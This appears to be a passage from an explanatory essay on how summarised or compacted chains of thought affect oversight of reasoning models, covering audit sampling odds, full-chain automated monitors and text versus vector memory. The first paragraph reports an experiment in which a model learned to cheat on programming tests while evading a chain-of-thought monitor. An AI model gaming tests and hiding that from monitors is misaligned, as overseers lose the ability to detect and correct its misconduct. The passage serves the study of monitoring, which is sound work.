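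Summaries could also become less informative if developers train models by punishing bad behaviour that appears in them. Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. The model cheated in 86.3% of its programs, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Further training reduced cheating to 26.6% and raised the share caught to 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest programs. The experiment used ordinary chains of thought, but a model under the same pressure would have less text to control in a summary.

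None of the three summarising systems rewards a model for being understood by a person, and Accordion-Thinking's RL has no penalty for drifting from the original model.

Readers can check the summaries against the discarded blocks if the operator saves their text. A chain of 32,000 tokens takes up gigabytes in the cache but only about 130 kilobytes as plain text. A log could link each summary to its block, so readers could start with the summaries and open the original wherever something looked odd. Users of services that return only encrypted compaction cannot do this themselves.

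A log of the reasoning helps only if someone reads it, and a fluent summary gives people little reason to do so. Random checks would often catch common faults but usually miss rare ones. If 5% of summaries were faulty, someone who compared 20 random summaries with their reasoning blocks would have a 64% chance of finding at least one fault. If one block in a thousand contained misconduct, the chance of finding any would be about 2%.

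To catch rare problems, an automated monitor should read all the blocks. It needs summaries less than a person does, because a model can read text much faster than it can write it. Yan, Zhu and colleagues trained OwlSight on chains of thought of up to 263,900 tokens by dividing them into overlapping windows and combining the two highest window scores. Summaries would then mainly help people understand and investigate what the monitor had flagged.

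People can use the summaries to inspect the reasoning only if the summaries remain text. Yan and colleagues list learned memory slots and other vector representations as future directions for InftyThink+, because these might store the reasoning more compactly and faithfully. Using them instead of text would leave people with no summary to read.
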